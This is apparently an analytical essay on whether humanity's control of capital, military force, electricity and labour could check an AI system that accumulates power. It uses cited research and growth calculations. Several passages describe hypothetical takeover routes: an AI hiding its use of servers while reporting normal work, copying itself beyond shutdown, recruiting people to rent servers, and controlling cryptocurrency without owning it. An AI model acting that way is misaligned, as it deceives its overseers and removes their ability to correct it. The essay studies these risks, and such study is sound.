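# Could humanity act as an older power that checks an AI system's accumulation of power?

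## The argument that humanity's resources would hold an AI in check

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence is that a system with its own aims might gather money, computers and influence until nobody could stop it. One reply is that people already control nearly everything, including the land, power stations, factories, banks, weapons, and the courts that settle who owns what. An AI system seeking power would start with almost nothing and would have to get past the people who hold the rest.

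In this argument, humanity is an older power, meaning an established holder of most resources that can block a newcomer's rise. Humanity here includes states, firms and legal systems as well as individual people. An older power can check a newcomer in four ways. It can refuse the newcomer the chips, electricity or bank account it needs. It can take back what the newcomer has gained, by switching off servers, freezing funds or seizing property. It can deter the newcomer from trying to gain power. Or it can outgrow the newcomer. If the human economy expands as fast as the newcomer does, the newcomer stays relatively small without a fight.

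### Power to do things, and power over people

Whether an AI gains power at humanity's expense depends on what "power" means. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to by growing rich, and the patients gain it by surviving. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, is different because it requires someone to be dominated.

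The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. That is a claim about power-to, whereas domination is the kind of power that one party always holds at another's expense. Moving straight from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it" therefore confuses the two kinds of power.

Bales still sees risks to people. A better mining technique can leave everyone with more metal, but theft or a rush to take the limited supply that is easily extracted leaves less for others. An AI could also use its new power to control people, or to remake the world in ways that are bad for them. Besides domination, Bales names two possible losses. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes, and it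 could happen without incapacitation. Bales imagines people who keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Daily life on Earth might be excellent, but humans would have no voice in most of what happened.

That case matters for an argument about resources because humanity becomes a minor power in it even though its holdings have hardly shrunk. Its resource share, the fraction of productive and military means that it controls, has collapsed.

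Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. The term doesn't cover a small group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves, or a world that grows too complicated for people to steer.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". How much advantage that takes depends on the surroundings. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that destroyed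 both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. So even if the argument from resources is right, it covers only gaining and keeping power, and a party with very few resources can sometimes still do enormous damage.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, making capability grow ever faster. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cautions that the loop need not run through a single system that rewrites itself, since many systems and laboratories could drive it together. Carlsmith also cautions that feedback loops can peter out, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs to explain why this one would not.

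### The six premises

Writers on AI risk seldom set the reply out in full. Spelled out, it needs six claims.

1. Humans hold nearly all the world's resources.
2. An AI could not outgrow the rest of the world.
3. An AI could not prevail from a much smaller share.
4. Humans would notice an AI's bid for power and act in time.
5. Facing that strength, the AI would do better to comply or trade than to fight.
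6. Humans would still command what they own.

The argument's first claim is that humans legally own property and companies and hold formal authority over organizations. This claim seems almost self-evident, and most of the argument's appeal comes from it.

The argument that an AI could not outgrow everyone else relies on how technologies usually spread. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a guest passage to Katja Grace's reading group, observes that a small group with a technical lead will normally still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. The group will also tend to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Both tendencies shrink the group's lead. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, adds that AI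 systems will probably work for human owners, who will receive the proceeds, so a system could be very valuable to the economy while having no money of its own.

The claim that an AI could not win from a small share of resources depends on how much intelligence is worth. Grace treats intelligence as one advantage among several, alongside money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average person in 21st-century America, who can have drinks brought from across the oceans. She attributes the difference to what each inherits from other people. Similarly, she notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, about as clever as people get, worked on it. On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than any person would probably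 make a noticeable contribution to a large project but could not replace a society.

The argument also requires people to notice that they need to use their strength, and then to act. Carlsmith calls this correction. A laboratory that sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is much harder to correct. One hope is that weaker systems will misbehave first, and clumsily, and that people will learn from the failures. Carlsmith also expects people to have much better tools for detecting and restraining such systems than they had in 2021, including other AI systems. Whether correction works depends on the response lag, which is the time from an AI's act to an effective human response, and on how far the AI can get in that time.

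If people are strong and alert, an AI has reason to keep the peace. According to Bales, an AI that used force could expect people to retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps by trying to shut it down. Where several powerful AI systems exist, people might also ally with some of them against others. Trade could get the AI the benefit of human labour with far less risk, and a trading partner has something to lose from a war. Bales offers this only as a possibility, and he notes that critics see human trade institutions as instruments of power too. But the argument from resources needs this reasoning to get from humanity's strength to a prediction about how an AI would behave.

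The last claim, that humans would still command what they own, is easy to overlook. Ownership is legal title, while control is the practical ability to decide how a thing is used. The two usually go together, and the law exists largely to keep them together, but they can separate. Suppose a general's drones obey software that nobody on the general's staff can inspect. The army still owns the drones, but it might not control them. Bales lists several assumptions behind fears of takeover, including that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. They could do so without transferring legal ownership of anything.

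The argument depends most on its final claim, that people can direct the resources they own. If they cannot, their nominal holdings give them nothing to block, confiscate or threaten with, and the opening claim is true but irrelevant. The argument might survive if one of its middle claims were false. Even if an AI could outgrow the world given ten undisturbed years, humans who noticed in the second year might still stop it. And if human institutions were slow to act, an AI that gained little ground in the meantime would still face a far more powerful opponent.

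### More power than everyone else together

The sharpest version of the argument is that a single entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who rejects this thesis, says he has heard it in conversation from people including Grace and Christiano. As he summarises it, an entity that wants to take over must either start with a great deal of power, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An intelligence explosion in one place could produce such growth, but proponents of the thesis think an explosion would more likely be spread across many places. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this point, among others, at length in 2008.

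The wording is Kokotajlo's. Christiano's own writing is more guarded and includes numbers. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which would make its budget as productive as ten trillion dollars. In the discussion underneath, he added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump on that scale was conceivable but unlikely. He also expected force to favour the incumbents. If a firm came to dominate the economy, he thought others were more likely to confiscate its assets than it was to get away with stealing theirs.

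As Kokotajlo states the thesis, the danger point comes when the AI's resources equal those of everyone else combined. This threshold is right only if a unit of resources is roughly as useful to one holder as to another, and it also depends on which resources are counted. Christiano himself described a scenario in which the capacity to do AI research abruptly goes from a small part of what matters to nearly all of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%, without having acquired anything. He considered this improbable too, but worth thinking about.

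The opposing view is that a large enough lead in intelligence makes starting resources unimportant. The usual comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans even though humans are physically weaker. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, though he agrees that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world. He also sees no reason to think human minds are near any limit. Neurons, for example, fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

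The view that an AI's greater intelligence would let it take control from humanity rests on an assumption that Grace illustrates with two imaginary people. Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more of everything else. The view requires that Charlotte still end up with more control. A rival assumption, which would favor humanity, is that whoever starts with more control will gain an even greater share. Grace calls both assumptions questionable and knows of no good theoretical reason to expect greater intelligence to win out over other advantages.

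Some people fall between the two camps and think the AI needs some share of the world's resources, but much less than half. In the 2014 discussion, a participant writing as diegocaleiro replied to Christiano that a project could aim for a well-chosen fraction of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and leave the rest of the economy alone. Neither this argument nor Kokotajlo's objection requires the AI to be godlike. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the 16th century show small forces beating far larger ones with only a moderate advantage.

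### What "acceleration in intelligence" can mean

People use "acceleration in intelligence" to mean at least three things, so there is no single answer to how much of it would be needed to overcome humanity's lead.

Sometimes they mean a higher level of capability, where the system is better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering or war, however quickly it got there. This level affects how much an AI could do with a small share of resources, but the total quantity of capability matters too. Grace remarks that AI systems which in total were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

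Sometimes they mean a faster rate of improvement, so that the next gain in capability takes months when the last took years. This gives people less time to notice trouble and respond, but it does not by itself put anyone ahead. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast take-off, in which capability rises very quickly, from a concentrated one, in which a single actor ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. If every laboratory and every government doubled the capability of its systems every four months, the balance between them would stay the same.

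Faster growth can also mean growth in the AI's own resources, such as money, chips, energy and factories. This kind of growth would bring a newcomer level with an older power, but an AI doesn't automatically gain resources by becoming more intelligent. A plant that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars, and some kinds of research need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, as Carlsmith points out. An AI might become ten times as capable in a year without owning any more than it did before.

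## What humanity holds today and what AI systems hold

The claim about human holdings is the easiest of the six to check, because governments and research institutes count most of the relevant things every year. The hard part is deciding what to count, since a flat in Madrid, an aircraft carrier and a chip factory would not be equally useful in stopping an AI system from gathering power.

### Humanity's holdings

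The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the world's real assets (real estate, infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property, whoever owns them) were worth $620 trillion in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* about the same research, put the world's total assets at nearly $1.8 quadrillion, but most of the difference consists of claims that people and firms have on one another. A mortgage, for example, is an asset for the bank and a debt for the homeowner, so it adds nothing to their combined wealth.

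Even $620 trillion is a poor measure of strength, because most of it is real estate. Households had $570 trillion of wealth in 2025, about half of it in real estate, and they own two-thirds of the world's real estate. That implies all real estate was worth roughly $430 trillion, which leaves about $190 trillion for infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property. Much of the $430 trillion is land rather than buildings. Hoffman's *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?* cites an estimate by the economists Davis and Palumbo that land makes up about half the value of American homes.

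The total that matters for a contest over production is lower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on whether a leader in AI could dominate economically, gives $400 trillion for the world's productive physical capital. Forethought estimated this by multiplying world output of about $100 trillion by an assumed capital-to-output ratio of four. A rough check gives a similar figure. If half of the $430 trillion is land, as in the United States, the buildings are worth $215 trillion, and adding the other $190 trillion gives $405 trillion. Some of that agreement is luck, since there is no reason to expect the American land share to hold everywhere.

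The estimate also depends on which prices are used. FRED's *Capital stock at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts China's capital alone at about $172 trillion in 2023. That would be more than two-fifths of Forethought's $400 trillion total for the whole world. The series uses purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, such as a bridge costing less to build in China than in America. So the $400 trillion figure could easily be wrong by a large factor, although an AI's share would be tiny whichever prices were used.

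Armed force is harder to value. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, or 2.5% of global GDP. The United States accounted for 33% of this and China for 12%. Ships and missiles last for decades, so a single year's spending understates the size of the existing arsenal.

Countries can also raise military spending enormously when they feel threatened. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its GDP on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. If the whole world went from 2.5% to 40%, it would spend about $46 trillion a year. But Ukraine reached 40% only after a full-scale invasion and with a great deal of foreign help. States also don't pool their budgets, and much of their military strength exists to counter other states. For example, SIPRI lists deterring China as one of the American goals for 2025.

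Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. AI already contributes to the systems states use to command these weapons. Every nuclear state keeps the details secret, so analysts can only assume that AI is used mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for decisions to launch.

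Humans also own the robots that AI systems could use to act in the physical world. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts about 2 million of them in China. These robots are programmable arms or similar machines, and few would be useful away from a production line. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. The world has around five billion people of working age, or about a thousand for every industrial robot.

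### What AI systems own, run and receive

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or hold a bank account in its own name.

AI systems operate much more than they own, but nobody knows how much they operate. The 5 million industrial robots are a poor proxy, since a typical welding arm repeats a movement that an engineer programmed, with no AI choosing what to weld. A proper count would also need a rule for when an AI system, rather than a person, is exercising discretion. If a shopkeeper has accepted every price a program recommended for two years, the program more or less sets the prices, but no statistical office would record it as doing so.

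Human spending on AI is easier to measure. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The $725 billion is a quarter of the world's military spending and more than twice China's military budget. Some of it goes to things like warehouses, so the amount spent on AI is smaller. The full $725 billion is less than 0.2% of the $400 trillion of productive capital. Adding the $410 billion that the same firms spent the year before raises the share to about 0.3%.

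Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 1.6% of the little over 30,000 terawatt-hours the world generates in a year. That share includes the data centres that store email and stream films. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. At full power for a year, it would use about 8 terawatt-hours, or 0.03% of the world's electricity.

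The amount of these resources that humans devote to AI shows how much they care about it, but AI systems do not own the resources and cannot sell them.

### Cognitive labour

So far the human lead looks overwhelming, but much less secure in cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, planning and writing a person could do at a desk.

The best-known attempt to quantify this is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI no smarter than humans could overpower humanity if there were enough of it. He imagined that a system able to do anything a person working remotely could do would arrive around 2036. His argument relies on the fact that developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

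Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for about 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. A developer who had just finished training could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky wrote that this would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

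The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the developer's machines did 10^30 operations in three months instead of a year, they must be four times as fast and could run 1.2 billion copies at once. If the developer rented the machines and spent its whole budget on training, it could not afford to run any copies. Karnofsky replied that a system with such obvious value would soon attract at least as much money again.

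The estimate's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs were guesses about 2036, and today's hardware has much less capacity. If a modern AI chip, with its cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts and sustains 10^15 operations per second, Colossus 2 could power about 470,000 such chips and would need 67 years to perform 10^30 operations. If each copy needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, it could run nearly 5 million copies at once. That is still an enormous staff, but only 0.1% of the number of working-age people. The power and speed figures for the chip are round numbers, so these results could be off by a factor of several.

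A human-level system built soon, with far fewer than 10^30 operations, would therefore probably start with a smaller population than Karnofsky described. Systems that reason at length before they answer may also need more computation to run than he assumed, which would reduce the population further, but more efficient methods of running a model would increase it.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had roughly 30,000 AI agents running at the same time in September 2026. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Because agents don't sleep, 30,000 of them running all week would work as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs. They aren't equivalent to 126,000 employees, though, because an agent may finish one job in minutes and get stuck on the next. Other companies run agents too, so the world total must be higher, but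 30,000 is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's hypothetical 300 million.

A large population of AI copies exists only while someone supplies it with chips and power. Three hundred million AI workers running in a few buildings that people can switch off are therefore weaker than their number suggests. Karnofsky raised this objection in Cold Takes but did not find it very reassuring. He thought that so many capable systems would probably find servers that were safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting people to rent them. He offered this as an illustration and called his more detailed account speculative.

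Forethought considers an extreme case in which a single company has a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The company would eventually control close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, because AI would do so much more thinking than people. But it would still own very little of the world's physical capital. Spending $1 trillion a year, it would need 200 years to buy half of a $400 trillion capital stock, even if the stock never grew and every owner agreed to sell.

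### How the share depends on the count

The table sets AI's part beside the world total for each of these measures. The last three rows are hypothetical.

| What is counted | World total | AI's part | AI's part as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership of real assets | $620 trillion | None | 0% |
| Authority to launch nuclear weapons | 9,745 usable warheads | None, analysts assume | 0% |
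| Property that AI systems operate for its owners | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Productive physical capital | $400 trillion | $725 billion, one year's capital spending by four firms | 0.2% |
| Annual world output | About $115 trillion | The same $725 billion | 0.6% |
| Electricity | About 30,000 TWh a year | 485 TWh, all data centres | 1.6% |
| Agents now running at Anthropic, against people of working age | 5 billion people | 30,000 agents | 0.0006% |
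| Human-level copies that Colossus 2 might host | 5 billion people | 4.7 million copies | 0.1% |
| Karnofsky's copies | 5 billion people | 300 million copies | 6% |
| Cognitive labour under a monopoly on advanced AI | All cognitive labour | Nearly all | Near 100% |

The claim that AI holds nothing and the claim that it could soon hold almost everything may both be numerically correct, because the first is about property and the second is about thinking. The argument from resources is well supported on property and, for now, on headcount. Its supporters should be more concerned about the row in the table that has no numbers.

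### Hard cases for ownership and control

That row is empty partly because it is hard to say when an AI system controls something a person owns. While the owner and the AI system have the same goals, nobody can tell which of them is in control. A reasonable test is what would happen if their goals conflicted.

An AI system might run a data centre, deciding which jobs go on which machines, adjusting the cooling and issuing passwords to staff. If the company that owns the building tells it to shut down half the machines and it refuses, an engineer may be able to walk over and cut the power. In that case the company has control, and the AI has only the role the company gave it. It is less clear who has control if the engineer relies on the AI's own reports to know which machines are running. Karnofsky describes an AI that uses a company's servers for its own purposes while every screen shows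 it working for the company. The owners would have lost control of what the machines do, and although they could still cut the power, they would see no reason to.

A firm whose managers approve everything its AI proposes is a different case, because nothing is hidden from them. The managers can say no at any time, and the law will back them. Whether that amounts to control depends on how much saying no would damage the firm. Managers who still understand the business could overrule the AI and carry on by themselves. If they have forgotten how to set a budget, or dismissed everyone who knew, they would have nothing to put in place of a rejected proposal, and using their veto would seriously damage the firm.

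Human owners often had little control over their assets even before AI. McKinsey finds that households own 95% of the world's net wealth, and that about a quarter of household wealth consists of shares and investment funds. A retired teacher with a pension fund may own a tiny share of a thousand companies and have no say in any of them. Humanity holds the world's capital, but a fairly small number of managers and officials direct it for everyone else. An AI that gained influence over those managers could affect how the capital is used without taking anything from owners like the teacher.

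An AI can control cryptocurrency without legally owning it. Anyone who knows the secret key to a Bitcoin wallet can spend what is in it, and the network does not check whether the spender is a legal person. An AI with the key can therefore spend the money, whatever a court would say about who owns it. But the AI still depends on other people. The key has to be stored on a computer, and whoever runs that computer may be able to read it. The money is also worth only what others will give for it, so the AI has to find someone willing to sell it server time or labour, and police can put pressure on that seller even if they cannot seize what is in the wallet.

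### Which holdings could be used against an AI

Much of humanity's wealth would not help in such a contest. Lichtenberg reports that households grew $40 trillion richer in 2025, but McKinsey estimates that only a fifth of that came from net new investment. Most of the rest came from rising prices. American companies' shares are worth 2.4 times the companies' net assets, and a crash could wipe out trillions of dollars without damaging any machines. Humanity as a whole also couldn't pay for a war by selling its houses, as one family could, because it would have nobody to sell them to.

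Nuclear weapons would be hard to use against an AI system. A warhead could destroy a data centre, but many of the largest ones are in the countries that own the warheads, and a government that wanted to close one on its own soil would do better to cut the power. If copies of the system were scattered over many countries, a nuclear strike would kill a great many people and probably miss some of the copies. Ordinary police and soldiers are more useful, since they can occupy a building without destroying it. The relevant force is therefore the one in the country where the servers are, and the world's $2,887 billion of military spending is a poor measure of it.

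The human holdings that would do most to check an AI are the small share it depends on. Data centres use 1.6% of the world's electricity, and control of the substations that supply them gives people a hold over AI. Owning the other 98% gives them no particular hold. Chip production gives several countries a similar hold, because its many steps are divided among them. Forethought argues that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Any of these countries could slow down an AI that needed more hardware by refusing to help make new chips, but this would not stop the chips the AI already had.

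Labour may be the most underrated thing that humanity holds. Workers maintain the power stations, drive the lorries and repair the cooling pumps, and 5 million robot arms cannot replace them. An AI that did all of the world's thinking would still need those workers, or machines that could do their jobs, to keep its computers running. The workers could refuse to help the AI if they knew they were working for it.

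## How fast an AI would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world

An AI system that controls $1 billion of productive capital has about 1/400,000 of the world's total. That is reassuring only if the share stays small, because if the AI's resources keep growing faster than everyone else's, they will eventually equal everyone else's.

### Steady growth

Suppose the AI's resources grow at a steady rate gA, and the rest of the world's at a steady rate gH. Steady growth at a rate g multiplies a starting amount by e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718, and doubles it every 0.69/g years. Let R be the rest of the world's resources today divided by the AI's. The AI reaches parity at the time T when e^(gA·T) = R·e^(gH·T). Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

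T = ln(R) / (gA − gH)

The denominator is the excess growth rate, which is the AI's growth rate minus the rest of the world's. If this rate is zero or negative, the AI never catches up, no matter how fast it grows.

The formula and the cases based on it are original calculations, not anyone's forecast. They use Forethought's figure of $400 trillion for the world's productive physical capital.

An AI that starts with $1 billion would have to double its resources 18.6 times to match the rest of the world, assuming the rest of the world doesn't grow. That means doubling every 6.4 months to get there in ten years, or every 20 days to get there in one. By comparison, an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

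An AI that starts with $1 trillion needs 8.6 doublings to match what the rest of the world has now. If it doubles every year while the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, it catches up in about 9 years. If the rest of the world instead doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 26 years.

If the rest of the world stands still, halving the AI's doubling time halves the time it needs to catch up. Starting with a thousand times more money has about the same effect, since it saves ten of the 18.6 doublings. Errors in the $400 trillion figure matter much less. If the true figure were ten times smaller, the AI would save 3.3 doublings. Taking existing capital from other people instead of building new capital saves just one doubling, because it shrinks the rest of the world's holdings and lets the AI draw level at $200 trillion instead of $400 trillion.

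An AI that started with $1 billion would hold less than 0.3% of the world's capital for more than half of the doublings it needed to overtake everyone else. Once it had 1% as much capital as everyone else combined, it would need fewer than seven more doublings to match them. People who judged the danger by the AI's current share would therefore see little to worry about for most of the time they had to respond.

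### Growth that speeds up with size

Steady growth may be the wrong model. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, argues that growth could become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. He expects this after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the work humans can do. At present an economy can build more machines but not more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could use its output to add labour, then use that labour to produce more output, and so on. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

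For his illustrations he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is a party's output at the start and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a party that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Output becomes infinite at the time 1/(k·Y0), which cannot happen, so the equation can only describe growth until some physical limit slows it.

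Growth of this kind favours whoever is already larger. If two parties have the same k, and one starts with 60% of output and the other with 40%, the larger is twice the size of the smaller halfway to the date at which the equation breaks down, and six times the size nine-tenths of the way there. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% bigger than another's, which at 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead on the same path. It stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, that lead is seven doublings, and its economy is 128 times as large.

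A small AI can overtake the rest of the world only if its k is much larger. This is also an original derivation. Let A0 and kA be the AI's starting output and constant, and H0 and kH those of the rest of the world. The AI's output reaches infinity at time 1/(kA·A0), and the rest of the world's at 1/(kH·H0). The AI gets there first only if kA·A0 is greater than kH·H0, which means that kA/kH must exceed H0/A0, the ratio R measured in output. Otherwise, the rest of the world stays ahead throughout. An AI with one 400,000th of the rest of the world's output would need a k more than 400,000 times theirs, meaning more than 400,000 times as much growth per unit of size.

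That requirement is the same as requiring the AI to have the higher growth rate at the start, and plenty of small firms grow faster than the world economy. Suppose a $1 billion AI started growing at a rate of 0.69 a year, enough to double its output in a year if the rate held steady, while the rest of the world grew at 3%. Its k would be about 9 million times theirs, and it would reach parity in 1.4 years, compared with 19 years under steady growth. This assumes that k stays constant, which is doubtful. A small firm can grow quickly because it buys its machines, power and parts from a much larger economy. It can't keep expanding that way once it needs a tenth of the world's steel.

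Superexponential growth protects humanity if people and the AI use the same methods, but it makes an AI with far better methods more dangerous.

### Davidson's case for a country

Countries that trade with one another can grow as a single, larger economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to pull ahead alone, the other countries could form a trading bloc with the remaining 75%, which would then outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

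He thinks a country that led in AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output today is a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the United States would produce about 72% of the world's output. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produces slightly more than half.

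The British example shows that a technological leader can multiply its share, but it is weaker than it looks. Britain's eightfold gain required an excess growth rate of only about half a percentage point a year over 400 years, and it left Britain far short of half the world. For an AI starting with $1 billion, an eightfold gain is only three of the 18.6 doublings it would need to overtake the rest of the world.

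Dependence on trade is another obstacle, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that America passes 50% of world output and then stops trading, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. America would still have more than half of what was left. If economies were by then doubling every year, or even every week, the lost output would soon return. A credible threat to stop trading might be enough to win America terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw gradually, accepting slower growth for a while instead of a fall in output.

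Davidson is much less sure what to make of technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to others. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. AI would also be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the country that leads in AI. Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories on how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation that they built, would then be in Germany.

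To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks this could happen if a small group seized the state, or if an alliance tightened its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, so that their country could dominate the world.

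A bloc that outgrew the others would also set a precedent for its own members to split. Of 100 people with equal shares, 51 could band together and leave 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson doesn't find this objection very strong, because the members might share an ideology or find a way to commit to staying together, and a single country's government can stop its regions from breaking away. An AI running as many cooperating copies might not face the problem, but copies with different aims would.

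His other route to dominance is to claim resources that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system's energy, so its share would not rise. But if the first to arrive in space could take nearly everything, a modest lead could become overwhelming. Expansion into space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Without that expansion, the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up.

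An AI would not need to expand into space to match the rest of the world's capital. If it built as much capital as everyone else now has, the world's stock would double once. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, which is between 11 and 12 doublings of the whole economy.

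Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would stop it by force.

### One company and nine doublings

Davidson's example of a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI is closer to the case of an AI that starts with little physical capital. The company might win its monopoly by automating its own research first, then using its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. Even with nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, it would need factories, machines and robots.

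The monopoly would not last, so the company has to convert its lead in thinking into a lead in physical capital before a rival develops equally good AI. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If that capital copied itself once a month, it would double nine times:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

This is more than the $400 trillion held by everyone else.

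Davidson thought it plausible but unlikely that a company could overtake the rest of the world. He had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion of capital would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The company would also have to keep the government from stepping in, and a state would have obvious reasons to worry about so much industry in private hands. But the company would be better coordinated than a country and could refuse any sale that revealed its methods.

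Davidson later added a correction that makes the outcome somewhat more likely. He had asked how fast capital could double when AGI arrives, but he now thinks the relevant moment is just after an intelligence explosion in AI software. By then the company would have much more capable systems to design its factories, and it would have had longer to experiment with robots. He did not give a new doubling time, and monthly doubling remains an assumption.

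The nine months matter only relative to how long capital takes to double. A three-year lead with capital doubling every four months would also give nine doublings. So would a nine-year lead with capital doubling once a year, but it is hard to imagine one company keeping the best AI to itself for nine years.

### How fast factories could build more factories

The most detailed estimates of the doubling time come from Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He studies what would happen in an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

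Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. He combines them with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. Then he removes human workers, adds the robots and computers that would replace them, and asks how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum rate.

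Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 60 cents' worth of machines. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so replacing them costs 6 cents. That leaves 44 cents for new machines, which is 73% of 60 cents, so the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 73% a year and double in a little under a year. Binder's calculation does the same for hundreds of products and also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

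In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. This shift explains much of the speed. If capital is worth four times annual output, as Forethought assumes for the world, an economy that reinvested everything could grow at no more than 25% a year, even if nothing wore out. But much of that capital is housing, shops and offices, which an economy of robots building robots would not need to copy.

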